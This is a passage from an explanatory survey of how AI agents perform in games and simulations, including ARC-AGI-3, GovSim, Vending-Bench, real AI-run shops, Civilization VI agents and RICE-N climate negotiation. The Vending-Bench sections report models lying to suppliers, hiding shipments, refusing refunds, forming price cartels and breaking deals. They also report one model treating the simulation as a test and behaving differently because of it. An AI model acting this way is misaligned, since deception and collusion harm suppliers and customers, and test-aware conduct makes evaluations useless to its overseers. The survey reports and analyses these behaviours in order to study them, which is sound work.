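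Fewer actions does not mean less effort overall, because thinking does not count as an action and the human testers' bonus did not reward using few moves. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of the games than people did to get the same result, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

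### Later scores and training on similar puzzles

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table gives one score per model, so small differences could reflect different harnesses. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its perfect score with a provider adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

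Smaller models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier collection of grid puzzles, which do not require exploration. Evidently, a model can be good at finding a pattern in a few examples and still be poor at exploring a game.

Keeping games secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not companies intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

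The Decoder raised the same possibility for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on comparable puzzles, although there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore overstate how much it had improved at unfamiliar games in general.

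The foundation's own competition shows that specialised preparation can produce a high score. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as methods built specifically for the ARC Prize. The games were new to these entries, but their builders knew what kind of game to expect. A system that is good at learning only grid puzzles can score well, so evidence of versatility has to include success at other kinds of tasks.

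### Why the foundation does not call this AGI

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI. After GPT-6 Astra's results, it called the model a major advance but kept to that position.

The foundation's reasons are that the games share one narrow format, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who has worked out a rule can therefore depend on it. Real situations are more complex and often have no definite end. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

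This is consistent with the foundation's view that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Solving them would be necessary for AGI but not sufficient. GPT-6 Astra had not yet met that condition. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, though it had come close to a perfect score with better memory.

### Togelius's challenge

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University and a co-author of both the 2011 proposal and *GVGAI-LLM*, doubts that AI can play an arbitrary new game. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a paper in which he and his colleagues wrote that a language model faces "almost certain failure" on a game it has not seen. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on the models in his group's updated benchmark: "They absolutely suck. All of them."

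NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* argues that systems that learn by trial and error need enormous amounts of practice, and that a change as small as shifting the colours on the screen can make them fail. Programs that search ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models learn mainly from text rather than from sequences of game situations and actions. When they succeed at a well-known game, it is often because people have built a harness specially for it.

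Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without earlier training on them, after only as much playing time as a person would need. For a skilled player, that might be tens of hours. The researchers think current AI is nowhere near passing this test and doubt that present methods are suited to it.

The ARC-AGI-3 results refute the broadest version of the claim, because GPT-6 Astra had not seen the semi-private games and was still far from certain to fail them, even in the standard harness. The results also weaken the argument about special harnesses, because the provider adapter was not built for any particular game. But they have little bearing on the proposed test, because popular video games involve demands that were deliberately left out of ARC-AGI-3.

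| | AI GameStore | ARC-AGI-3 | Togelius's proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 remakes of popular games | 135 original puzzles | Top 100 on Steam or the App Store |
| Instructions | Description of each game | None | Whatever the game provides |
| Time pressure | In 45 games, but paused for models | None | In many games |
| Length of play for a person | 2 minutes | Usually under 10 minutes | Up to tens of hours |
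| Best published AI result | 8.5% of human median, or 12.5% on ten games | 100% | None |

Time pressure alone could make a large difference, since GPT-6 Astra did far worse at the short video games that Luo and colleagues describe when the games ran in real time. Length could matter as much. A typical ARC-AGI-3 game takes minutes, but in a 30-hour game a player has to remember discoveries from the first hour and notice when they no longer apply.

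AI GameStore's results fit Togelius's view better, but they come from older models and only two minutes of play. Popular Science also cites SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system that can play some 3D games it was not trained on, as a sign of progress. To test the challenge directly, researchers would need to give current models newly released games, let them play in real time for as long as people do, and compare the models with people hour by hour.

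## Simulations of resource allocation, business and government

A management simulation gives the player money, stock or a population to look after over many decisions, often hundreds, and usually scores what is left at the end. Most of the games described so far end when somebody wins or solves the last level. In a management simulation, an early mistake such as overpaying for stock leaves less money for later decisions, and the player has to keep track of orders and promises made long ago. As with the simulated shop discussed earlier, a high score partly measures how well the player's approach fits the designers' assumptions.

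A manager may have no opponent. Even when a manager has rivals, trying to beat them can be a poor way to manage, as a small allocation game shows.

### Beating a rival and managing well

Two players bid for shares of a prize worth 100. Both pay what they bid, and they split the prize in proportion to their bids. A player who bids x against a rival's bid of y therefore nets

100x/(x + y) − x

If both bid 25, each receives half the prize and nets 50 − 25 = 25. If one player raises their bid to 30, that player nets 24.5, and lowering it to 20 nets 24.4. Neither player can do better by changing only their own bid, so bids of 25 are the game's Nash equilibrium.

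If both bid 5, each still receives half the prize and nets 45. These low bids are not an equilibrium, because each player would gain by bidding more. The best reply to a bid of 5 is about 17.4, which nets the bidder 60.3 and the rival 17.4. Players can sustain low bids only if they trust each other or expect to meet again.

Now suppose a player cares only about finishing ahead. A player who bids 50 can never finish behind. Against a rival who bids 5, that player nets 40.9 and the rival nets 4.1. But if both players bid 50, they spend the whole prize between them and net nothing.

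| Both players bid | Each player nets | The seller collects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 45 | 10 |

A player who always bid 50 would look faultless in a tournament that counted only wins, but seriously flawed in a test that counted money. The last column shows that good management for the bidders costs the seller most of its income. Two companies that agreed to bid this way in a real auction could be breaking competition law.

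The game is also flawed because it sets no minimum bid. If two players both bid 0.01, each nets almost 50, whereas a real seller would probably set a minimum price. A player exploits a simulator when a strategy succeeds only because the simulation differs from what it represents. Such differences are easy to see in a game with one formula but much harder to find in a simulated company.

### Language models sharing a resource

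*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro on this game. The prize was worth 2 instead of 100, so the equilibrium bid was 0.5. The agents could communicate only through their bids.

The result depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over many rounds changed their actions slowly and explored little. When the prompt did not mention how long the game would last, play became unstable.

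A further prompt stated that everyone would profit if all players cut their bids together. It set low-bid cooperation as the goal and included advice to punish a rival who took advantage. The agents then lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. In one game, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first received the smaller share, but its profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.57, so it kept its bid instead of retaliating.

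Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they play for several rounds and know that one player's gain need not be another's loss. However, the prompt included the cooperative strategy, so the experiment is good evidence that the model can carry out such a plan but weak evidence that it would think of one.

The same researchers tried a game in which two agents choose quantities and the price rises with the total. The agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each and moved to 3.75 within five rounds, which raised each agent's profit per round from 25 to 28.1. When the researchers made one agent take more, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back. Cooperation faded as the last round approached. In games with more than two players, agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to work out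 their own profit. No people played either game, so the results don't show whether the models cooperate more or less than humans would.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which tests whether a group can avoid using up a shared resource. In one version, five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit.

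The group can therefore take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If each agent takes 12 tonnes instead, the group empties the lake in the third month. The first month's catch of 60 tonnes leaves 40, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, less than the 60 the agents try to take next.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and two similar ones, about a shared pasture and pollution. Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk to each other and better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

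GovSim tested models from 2024 and earlier, with no human players for comparison. The researchers wrote the rules, including the exact doubling of the fish stock, so an agent that works out the safe catch can always rely on it, whereas a real fishing community has to argue about how many fish there are. Agents could therefore succeed in GovSim largely through arithmetic. Their failures are more informative, because a group that can't restrain itself when the limit is certain is unlikely to do so when the limit is disputed.

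### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench, the best-known test of language models in business, comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the original version (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into what Petersson calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

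In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The location costs $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The simulation stops early if the fee goes unpaid for more than ten days in a row. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. It can also keep notes and set reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

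The second version added problems that Andon Labs had encountered with real vending machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Simulating a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the instructions, only the final bank balance counts.

Scores have risen quickly. The table lists five models' average balances and the conduct that Andon Labs described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

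| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when it had competitors |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

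Each average comes from only five or six runs. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is large compared with the published margins of about $1,100 and $2,100. Claude Opus 5's lead over the older Opus 4.7 is only $245, far too small to rank them. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned almost as much.

There is no true human baseline for these scores. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the estimated $63,000. But a person who had to find suppliers and discover what sells, with the same tools and information as the models, might earn much less than the estimate.

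### What the bank balance leaves out

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it asked its supplier for lower prices and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying those lower prices, and the competitor matched them.

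The lie saved money because the simulated supplier accepted the figures. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or hear the truth from someone else in the trade. If real suppliers are harder to fool, part of the model's profit comes from exploiting the simulator.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so lying is not necessary for a high score. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so neither comparison shows how much lying affects earnings. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run the same model with and without a rule against deception.

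In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulation, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Agreeing to keep prices high harms customers, just as the low bids in the allocation game harm the seller. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined such cartels in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

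Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its four Arena games and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of those games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three earned less than they had when playing alone, as one would expect when machines compete for the same customers.

Newer models do not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back from Opus 4.8 towards earlier, more deceptive models, and suggests that models find ways to justify such conduct to themselves. TechRepublic cautions that a simulation can't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. The instruction to care only about the bank balance is also unusual, and a real owner would expect a manager to obey the law without being told.

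### Knowing how the simulation works

A model can also gain an advantage by knowing the formulas behind a simulation. Suppose a drink costs $1 and sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 20-cent increase in price reduces sales by one can a day. At $2 the daily profit is $10. At $2.50 it is 7.5 × $1.50 = $11.25, the maximum. A shopkeeper would have to experiment for weeks to find that price, because weather and chance also affect sales. A model that knew the formula could calculate it on the first day.

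This is possible because the design of Vending-Bench is public. In November 2026, the Chinese report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* by 新智元 described how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper during a run. The model wrote that each product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales.

This knowledge did not help Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked only 12th. In its reasoning, it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But if a model runs a shop differently when it suspects a test, its score, high or low, is poor evidence of how it would run a real one.

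Designers could reduce the problem by changing the demand formula between runs without announcing it. They could also write a simple program that uses the formula to set prices. If that program beat most models, knowledge of the formula would be a plausible explanation for a high score. If it did badly, high scores would have to come from something else, such as finding good suppliers. Andon Labs found that the best models tended to get good purchase prices and use their tools steadily all year, which suggests that pricing formulas only partly explain high scores.

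### Real shops

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also put language models in charge of real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. The agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning, and none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

Several things went wrong that the simulation lacked or made easier.

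- Real customers tried to manipulate the machine. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the one in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. It had started with $1,000 and also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Simulated shoppers buy according to a formula, so they cannot talk the price down.
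- Agents tried too hard to please people. One offered customers credits at its Happy Hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.
- Payments could go astray. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model running a small shop in the company's office told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. In Vending-Bench 2, card payments arrive automatically.
- Customers did not always come. Slashdot's headline about a visit to Andon Labs' San Francisco store in September 2026 mentioned "No Customers, Nothing Useful". The simulated machine comes with demand built in.
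- Physical goods and places caused trouble. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with two members of Andon Labs, names perishable stock and geography among the difficulties.

The best-documented shops used older models than those at the top of the leaderboard, so the comparison is imperfect. A model's failure to run a vending machine in 2025 does not show that GPT-6 Astra would fail with the same machine. A fair test would put the same models in both settings and check whether those that earn more in the simulation also earn more in the shop.

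In a newer Andon Labs project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete to make a profit in the real world rather than in a simulation. In early December 2026, the project's page showed 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes. They had made 12 sales in total, and ten of them had made none. All 15 were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503.

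Many human start-ups also begin with losses, so these early figures are weak evidence of how the businesses will end up. They do show how much of the work of starting a business Vending-Bench leaves out. A model there starts with a working machine in a busy city and is told what kind of business to run, while here it also has to decide what to sell and persuade strangers to buy it.

### A virtual car company

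A 2024 experiment at Cambridge Judge Business School compared AI with people in the same business game. Players ran a virtual car company, making decisions such as how to design and price its products. The game used real data on prices, car sales and economic trends, including the disruption caused by COVID-19. The school's *New research* (2024) reports that 344 people took part between February and July of that year.

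The AI player was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It beat most of the human players on measures such as market share and profitability, but the game's virtual board of directors dismissed it as chief executive sooner. The model coped badly with unpredictable shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic.

Which player did better therefore depends on the measure. An investor might prefer the one who gained the most market share before being dismissed, and an employee the one who kept the company stable. GPT-4o could have tuned the company so closely to normal conditions that it had little in reserve for bad ones, which would explain both results.

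The experiment's main strength is that hundreds of people played the same game; Vending-Bench 2 has no such group of human players. But the players were students and executives from a bank, not heads of car companies, so the experiment does not support the broad title of the *Harvard Business Review* article about it, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*. People also bring habits from their own industries, which may help in a real company but hurt in a game.

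Strategize.inc, whose founder Hamza Mudassir co-wrote the article, designed the game. The designers decided how buyers would respond to each choice and what would make the board lose patience. Real data make such rules more believable but cannot show what would have happened after a decision that no company made. A player could succeed by finding a combination of price and design that the game's formulas happened to reward. The failures during shocks are consistent with this, but also with a manager who was good in ordinary times and poor in a crisis.

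The authors concluded that AI could improve planning and prevent costly mistakes while people kept responsibility for judgement and ethics. They did not recommend replacing chief executives. The result is badly out of date as a measure of current AI, because GPT-4o is several generations old.

### Running a civilisation

Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI tools for governments, first tried to measure how useful such tools were with 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and parliamentary procedure. GPT-5 answered 99.26% correctly. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), he explains that the quiz measured what models remember, but he wanted to know whether they could pursue a goal through hundreds of decisions and notice when circumstances changed. So he turned to *Civilization VI*, a commercial strategy game in which each player develops a civilisation over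 several thousand years.

The game can be won in six ways, including scientific progress, military conquest and cultural influence. In one of Wilkinson's games, an agent had strong trade and alliances and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns it did not notice the spread of French culture, which threatened to win the game for France. By the time it noticed, it had no peaceful way to respond. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed the city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, though not through the cultural victory the agent was trying to prevent.

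Wilkinson's agents receive information as text, and only when they ask for it, whereas a person playing the game sees the map, the scores and a stream of notifications. The agents have 76 tools, each of which reveals or changes one part of the game. An agent cannot see an enemy army two spaces from a city unless it has requested a list of nearby units.

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CivBench*, using 23 full games of *Civilization VI* against its built-in computer opponents. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents won three games, all by science victory and all on the easier of two maps. Three wins are too few to rank the models, so the researchers examined what the agents did during the games.

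All the agents had a written guide advising them to check every rival's progress towards victory at least once every 20 turns, but they checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns.

In the other 12 defeats, the agent did check and still lost, so the study does not establish that more frequent checks would have prevented any of the eight defeats. Researchers could measure the effect of more frequent checks by having the software deliver a report every 20 turns and comparing the results.

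The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. They kept a diary with concrete intentions, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues followed 142 of these intentions for ten turns each, giving half credit for partial completion. The models scored between 48% and 66%. Some of the abandoned plans may have been sensible changes of mind, which the measure doesn't distinguish from forgetfulness. Doubling the period to 20 turns raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the missing actions were not just late.

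The game's developer, Firaxis Games, wrote the rules to entertain people, so the researchers could not tailor them to suit or defeat language models, but they wrote the tools, the text descriptions and the guide. Neither people nor a simple scripted program played through the same text interface, so it is hard to know how much of the poor play is due to the models and how much to seeing the game through 76 separate tools.

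A *Civilization VI* player can also cheat simply by saving the game before a risky battle and reloading it after a defeat. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing three attempts would raise the chance of winning the battle to 87.5%. Wilkinson (2026) marks runs that used this trick in the published *civ6-mcp* data so that they do not count.

Three wins in 23 games are weak evidence of which model is better, and each game takes hours and costs between $31 and $229. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from each game in another benchmark, also called *CivBench*. They have language models compete at the older *Civilization V*, and they estimate each player's chance of victory turn by turn. These estimates would distinguish a model that led for most of a game and lost at the end from one that never had a chance.

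Wilkinson compares the game with policy-making because decisions have consequences many years later, in systems that nobody fully understands. The comparison is limited because governments have no final victory to reach, and their citizens can object, vote or leave in ways that the game barely represents. The agent's failure to check available information is more likely to matter outside the game, because many office agents also see only what they request. An agent that manages a company's accounts could miss an unpaid tax bill because it didn't check for one, just as Wilkinson's agent missed France.

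## Climate and climate-policy simulations

In a climate-policy simulation, each player's result depends on how much the others emit. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost alone, but every country shares the benefit of a cooler climate. The players face much the same temptation as the fishing agents in GovSim, except that the damage takes decades to appear.

A good result in such a simulation might support any of three claims:

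- The agent optimises the simulator, meaning that its choices score well under the simulator's rules.
- The agent behaves as people do, including their concessions and mistakes.
- The agent's advice would work in the world.

Claims that an agent optimises well, models governments accurately, or gives good policy advice each need separate evidence. A perfect optimiser could be a poor model of how a government behaves, and an agent that imitated governments well would repeat their errors. Either could give bad advice if the simulator misrepresents the economy or the climate.

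### Ten regions and one damage figure

Suppose ten regions can each pay 5 to cut their emissions, and each cut spares every region 1 in climate damage. A cut is worth 10 to the group, but the region that pays for it gets back only 1, so it loses 4. If all ten regions cut, each gains 5 (10 − 5), but a region that refuses while the other nine cut gains 9. Each region therefore does better by refusing, even though the group does best when all of them cut.

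Now suppose each cut spares every region only 0.4. It still costs 5 but is worth only 4 to the whole group. If all ten regions cut, each loses 1.

| Value of a cut to each region | Gain to the group per cut | Gain to the region that pays | Best for the group | Best for a selfish region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +55 | +1 | Cut | Cut |
| 1 | +5 | −4 | Cut | Don't cut |
| 0.4 | −1 | −4.6 | Don't cut | Don't cut |

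What counts as skilled play depends on the value assigned to an emissions cut, which is an assumption about climate damage. If agents are scored on the group's total, one that always cuts plays perfectly when a cut is worth 1 but wastefully when it is worth 0.4, with the threshold at 0.5. An agent scored on its own total should refuse to cut at either value. Designers therefore have to choose a damage figure and decide whose gains matter before they can score any agent.

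The same assumption affects how to judge an agreement. If a cut is worth 1, a fine of 5 for breaking a promise to cut is enough to make every region keep its promise. The fine would also work if a cut were worth 0.4, but every region would then be worse off when they all kept their promises.

### How RICE-N works

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation of the world's climate and economy in which regions negotiate with each other. It is built on RICE, an established economic model of climate change. Economists usually set each region's policy in such models by hand or calculate an ideal one. In RICE-N, each region is an agent that learns through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and favouring those that bring higher rewards.

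Each step represents five years. After negotiating, every region chooses how much of its output to save, what share of its emissions to cut, what to import, how much it is willing to export and which tariffs to charge. The simulation then applies the following equations. The carbon and temperature equations describe the whole world, and the others apply to each region separately.

| Quantity | Equation | Meaning |
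|---|---|---|
| Output | Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ) | Technology A, capital K and population L produce goods |
| Emissions | E = E_land + σ × A × (1 − μ) × Y | Production emits carbon, except for the share μ that the region cuts |
| Carbon | M_next = Φ_M × M + B_M × (sum of all E) | Emissions enter the air, and carbon moves between the air, upper ocean and deep ocean |
| Heating | F = F₂ × log₂(M_air/M_1750) | Each doubling of carbon in the air adds the same amount of heating, F₂ |
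| Temperature | T_next = Φ_T × T + B_T × F | The surface warms and exchanges heat with the deep ocean |
| Net output | Q = (1 − a₁T − a₂T²) × (1 − θ₁μ^θ₂) × Y | Warming and the cost of cuts each take a share of output |
| Capital | K_next = (1 − δ)⁵ × K + 5 × s × Q | Old capital wears out, and the region adds the share s that it saves |
| Reward | r = L/(1 − α) × (C/L)^(1−α) | People benefit from consumption C, but extra goods add less when they already have plenty |

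Suppose a region produces 100 a year and loses 2% to warming and 1% to emission cuts. Its net output is 100 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 97. If it saves a quarter of that, it invests about 24 and has 73 left to consume or export. Deeper emission cuts would lower that 73 immediately, while the reduction in warming would come later and benefit every region.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the model's general parameters to real data, but the regions are fictitious. Goods trade at fixed prices. The model uses one global temperature, a simplification inherited from RICE. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes that this ignores regional differences, especially the faster warming near the poles.

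### What negotiation changes in RICE-N

In the simplest protocol, Bilateral Negotiation, every region makes an offer to every other, so ten regions would make 90 offers. Region A might promise to cut 30% of its emissions if region B cuts 40%. If B accepts, those figures become their minimum cuts. A region that accepts several deals has to meet the highest of its promises.

*AI4GCC* (2023), by a team working with RICE-N, describes the Basic Club protocol, which adds trade penalties. Every five years, regions propose target rates for emission cuts, accept or reject each other's proposals, and commit to the highest rate they accepted. Regions with the same commitment form a club. They charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less, and the tariff rises as the exporter's rate falls. For example, if the tariff were half the gap between the club's rate and the exporter's, a club that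 cuts emissions by 60% would charge 20% on goods from a region that cuts them by 20%.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the simulation 100 times with Bilateral Negotiation and 100 times without negotiation. The simulated world warmed less with negotiation. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) later compared both protocols with a baseline without negotiation. Both protocols significantly reduced warming with a minor drop in production, and they spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a climate club with border tariffs sustained itself in the versions tested.

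In the basic version of RICE-N, the software enforces climate agreements, although Zhang and colleagues started from the premise that no world authority can. The software removes any choice below the agreed rate, so a region can refuse a deal but cannot break one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic than letting regions detect and punish violations. This enforcement limits what can be concluded from the 2022 result.

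RICE-N was also designed to compare negotiation rules rather than players. In a competition based on it, entrants could change the negotiation protocol but not the climate or economic equations, and every agent still had to maximise its own region's reward, so any improvement was supposed to come from the protocol. The score combined a climate index and an economic index, each measured against the extremes of cutting no emissions and cutting all of them.

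The competition measured the area covered by an entry's best trade-offs, to avoid deciding how much economic growth a cooler climate is worth. Suppose one version of a protocol scores 0.6 on climate and 0.5 on the economy, measured from a reference point of zero on both. It covers an area of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A second version that scores 0.3 on climate and 0.8 on the economy adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09, for a total of 0.39. The entry earns credit for both options, and policymakers can choose between them.

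These results are suggestive but incomplete evidence that the agents optimise the simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that learning agents lack the proof of optimality that classical RICE provides, and that results can vary with the random starting point. A stricter test, similar to exploitability in poker, would measure how much one region could gain by retraining while the others kept their strategies.

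Designers can also remove the conflict between regions by giving them a shared reward. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes JUSTICE, a related simulation in which 12 regions share a team reward based on global temperature and economic output. If the agents in the ten-region example shared a reward, they would all cut when a cut was worth 1, without any agreement. Their success would show that they could find a good joint plan, but not that they could cooperate when their interests differed.

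### A fast approximation of the CICERO climate model

RICE-N's climate equations cover only carbon dioxide, but other emissions also matter, partly because they affect temperature over different timescales. Methane warms the planet strongly but lasts only about a decade in the air. Burning less coal also reduces sulphur dioxide, which cools the planet, so cleaner energy can cause some warming in the short term.

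CICERO-SCM, a simplified climate model, handles 40 gases and other pollutants but takes almost half a second to simulate each year. Reinforcement learning may need ten million such calculations, which would take about 54 days. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen and Rodrigues (2025) therefore trained a neural network to imitate CICERO-SCM, using 20,000 possible paths of future emissions. The network needs about 0.0004 seconds per calculation, or roughly an hour for ten million. Its results typically differed from CICERO-SCM's by about 0.0004°C.

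A small error in the network could still matter if agents learned to exploit it. To check this, Lassen and Rodrigues trained four identical countries with CICERO-SCM and again with the network, and the countries learned the same policies. A game with ten different countries was too slow to train with CICERO-SCM, so the researchers ran 1,000 emission paths from the network-based training through CICERO-SCM. The two models ranked the paths almost identically. These are good tests of whether the network matches CICERO-SCM, but they do not test the assumed costs of warming or of emission cuts.

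The October 2026 game in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* combines this approach with negotiation. The game runs to 2085 and then adds 15 years of expected damage. The 2025 accuracy tests stopped at 2075, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the years after that.

| | RICE-N | October 2026 game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Fictitious regions with different economies | Four identical countries |
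| Time | Five-year steps | 70 yearly steps |
| Choices | Savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs | Effort on energy, methane and land use, and spending on prevention |
| Climate | Carbon dioxide only | Several gases |
| Economy | Output, capital and trade | Only the costs of damage and policies |
| Climate damage | Depends on T and T² | Depends on T⁴ |
| Breaking an agreement | Impossible in the basic version | Possible, sometimes with a penalty |

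Doubling the warming (T) from 1.5°C to 3°C would multiply the damage by 4 in RICE-N if only its T² term mattered, but by 16 under the T⁴ formula, before any benefit from prevention. An agent that had learned from the T² formula could badly underestimate the value of avoiding high temperatures under the T⁴ formula.

How well the training method appears to perform depends heavily on the damage figure assumed in the game. When agreements carried no penalties, the researchers compared the learned policies with a simple rule under which all four countries made the same fixed effort. The learned policies had about 1% higher total costs than the rule when damage was low, and 8–10% higher costs when it was high.

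Free-riding explains the gap. With medium damage, each country's reward under the equal-effort rule was −21.78 (rewards are negative because they represent costs). If one country reduced its effort, its own reward improved to −21.69, while the other three countries' rewards fell to −21.87 each. The total fell from −87.12 to about −87.3. These differences are smaller than in the ten-region example, but the incentive to free-ride is the same.

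The researchers then penalised countries that did less on methane than they had promised. Methane was the only subject of the negotiations. The table gives the range over three training runs with medium damage.

| Penalty | Total reward, excluding penalties | Peak warming | What the countries did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56°C | Free-riding |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48°C | Broke 5–15 of 69 commitments |
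| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | About 1.47°C | Kept all commitments |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48°C | Avoided ambitious commitments |

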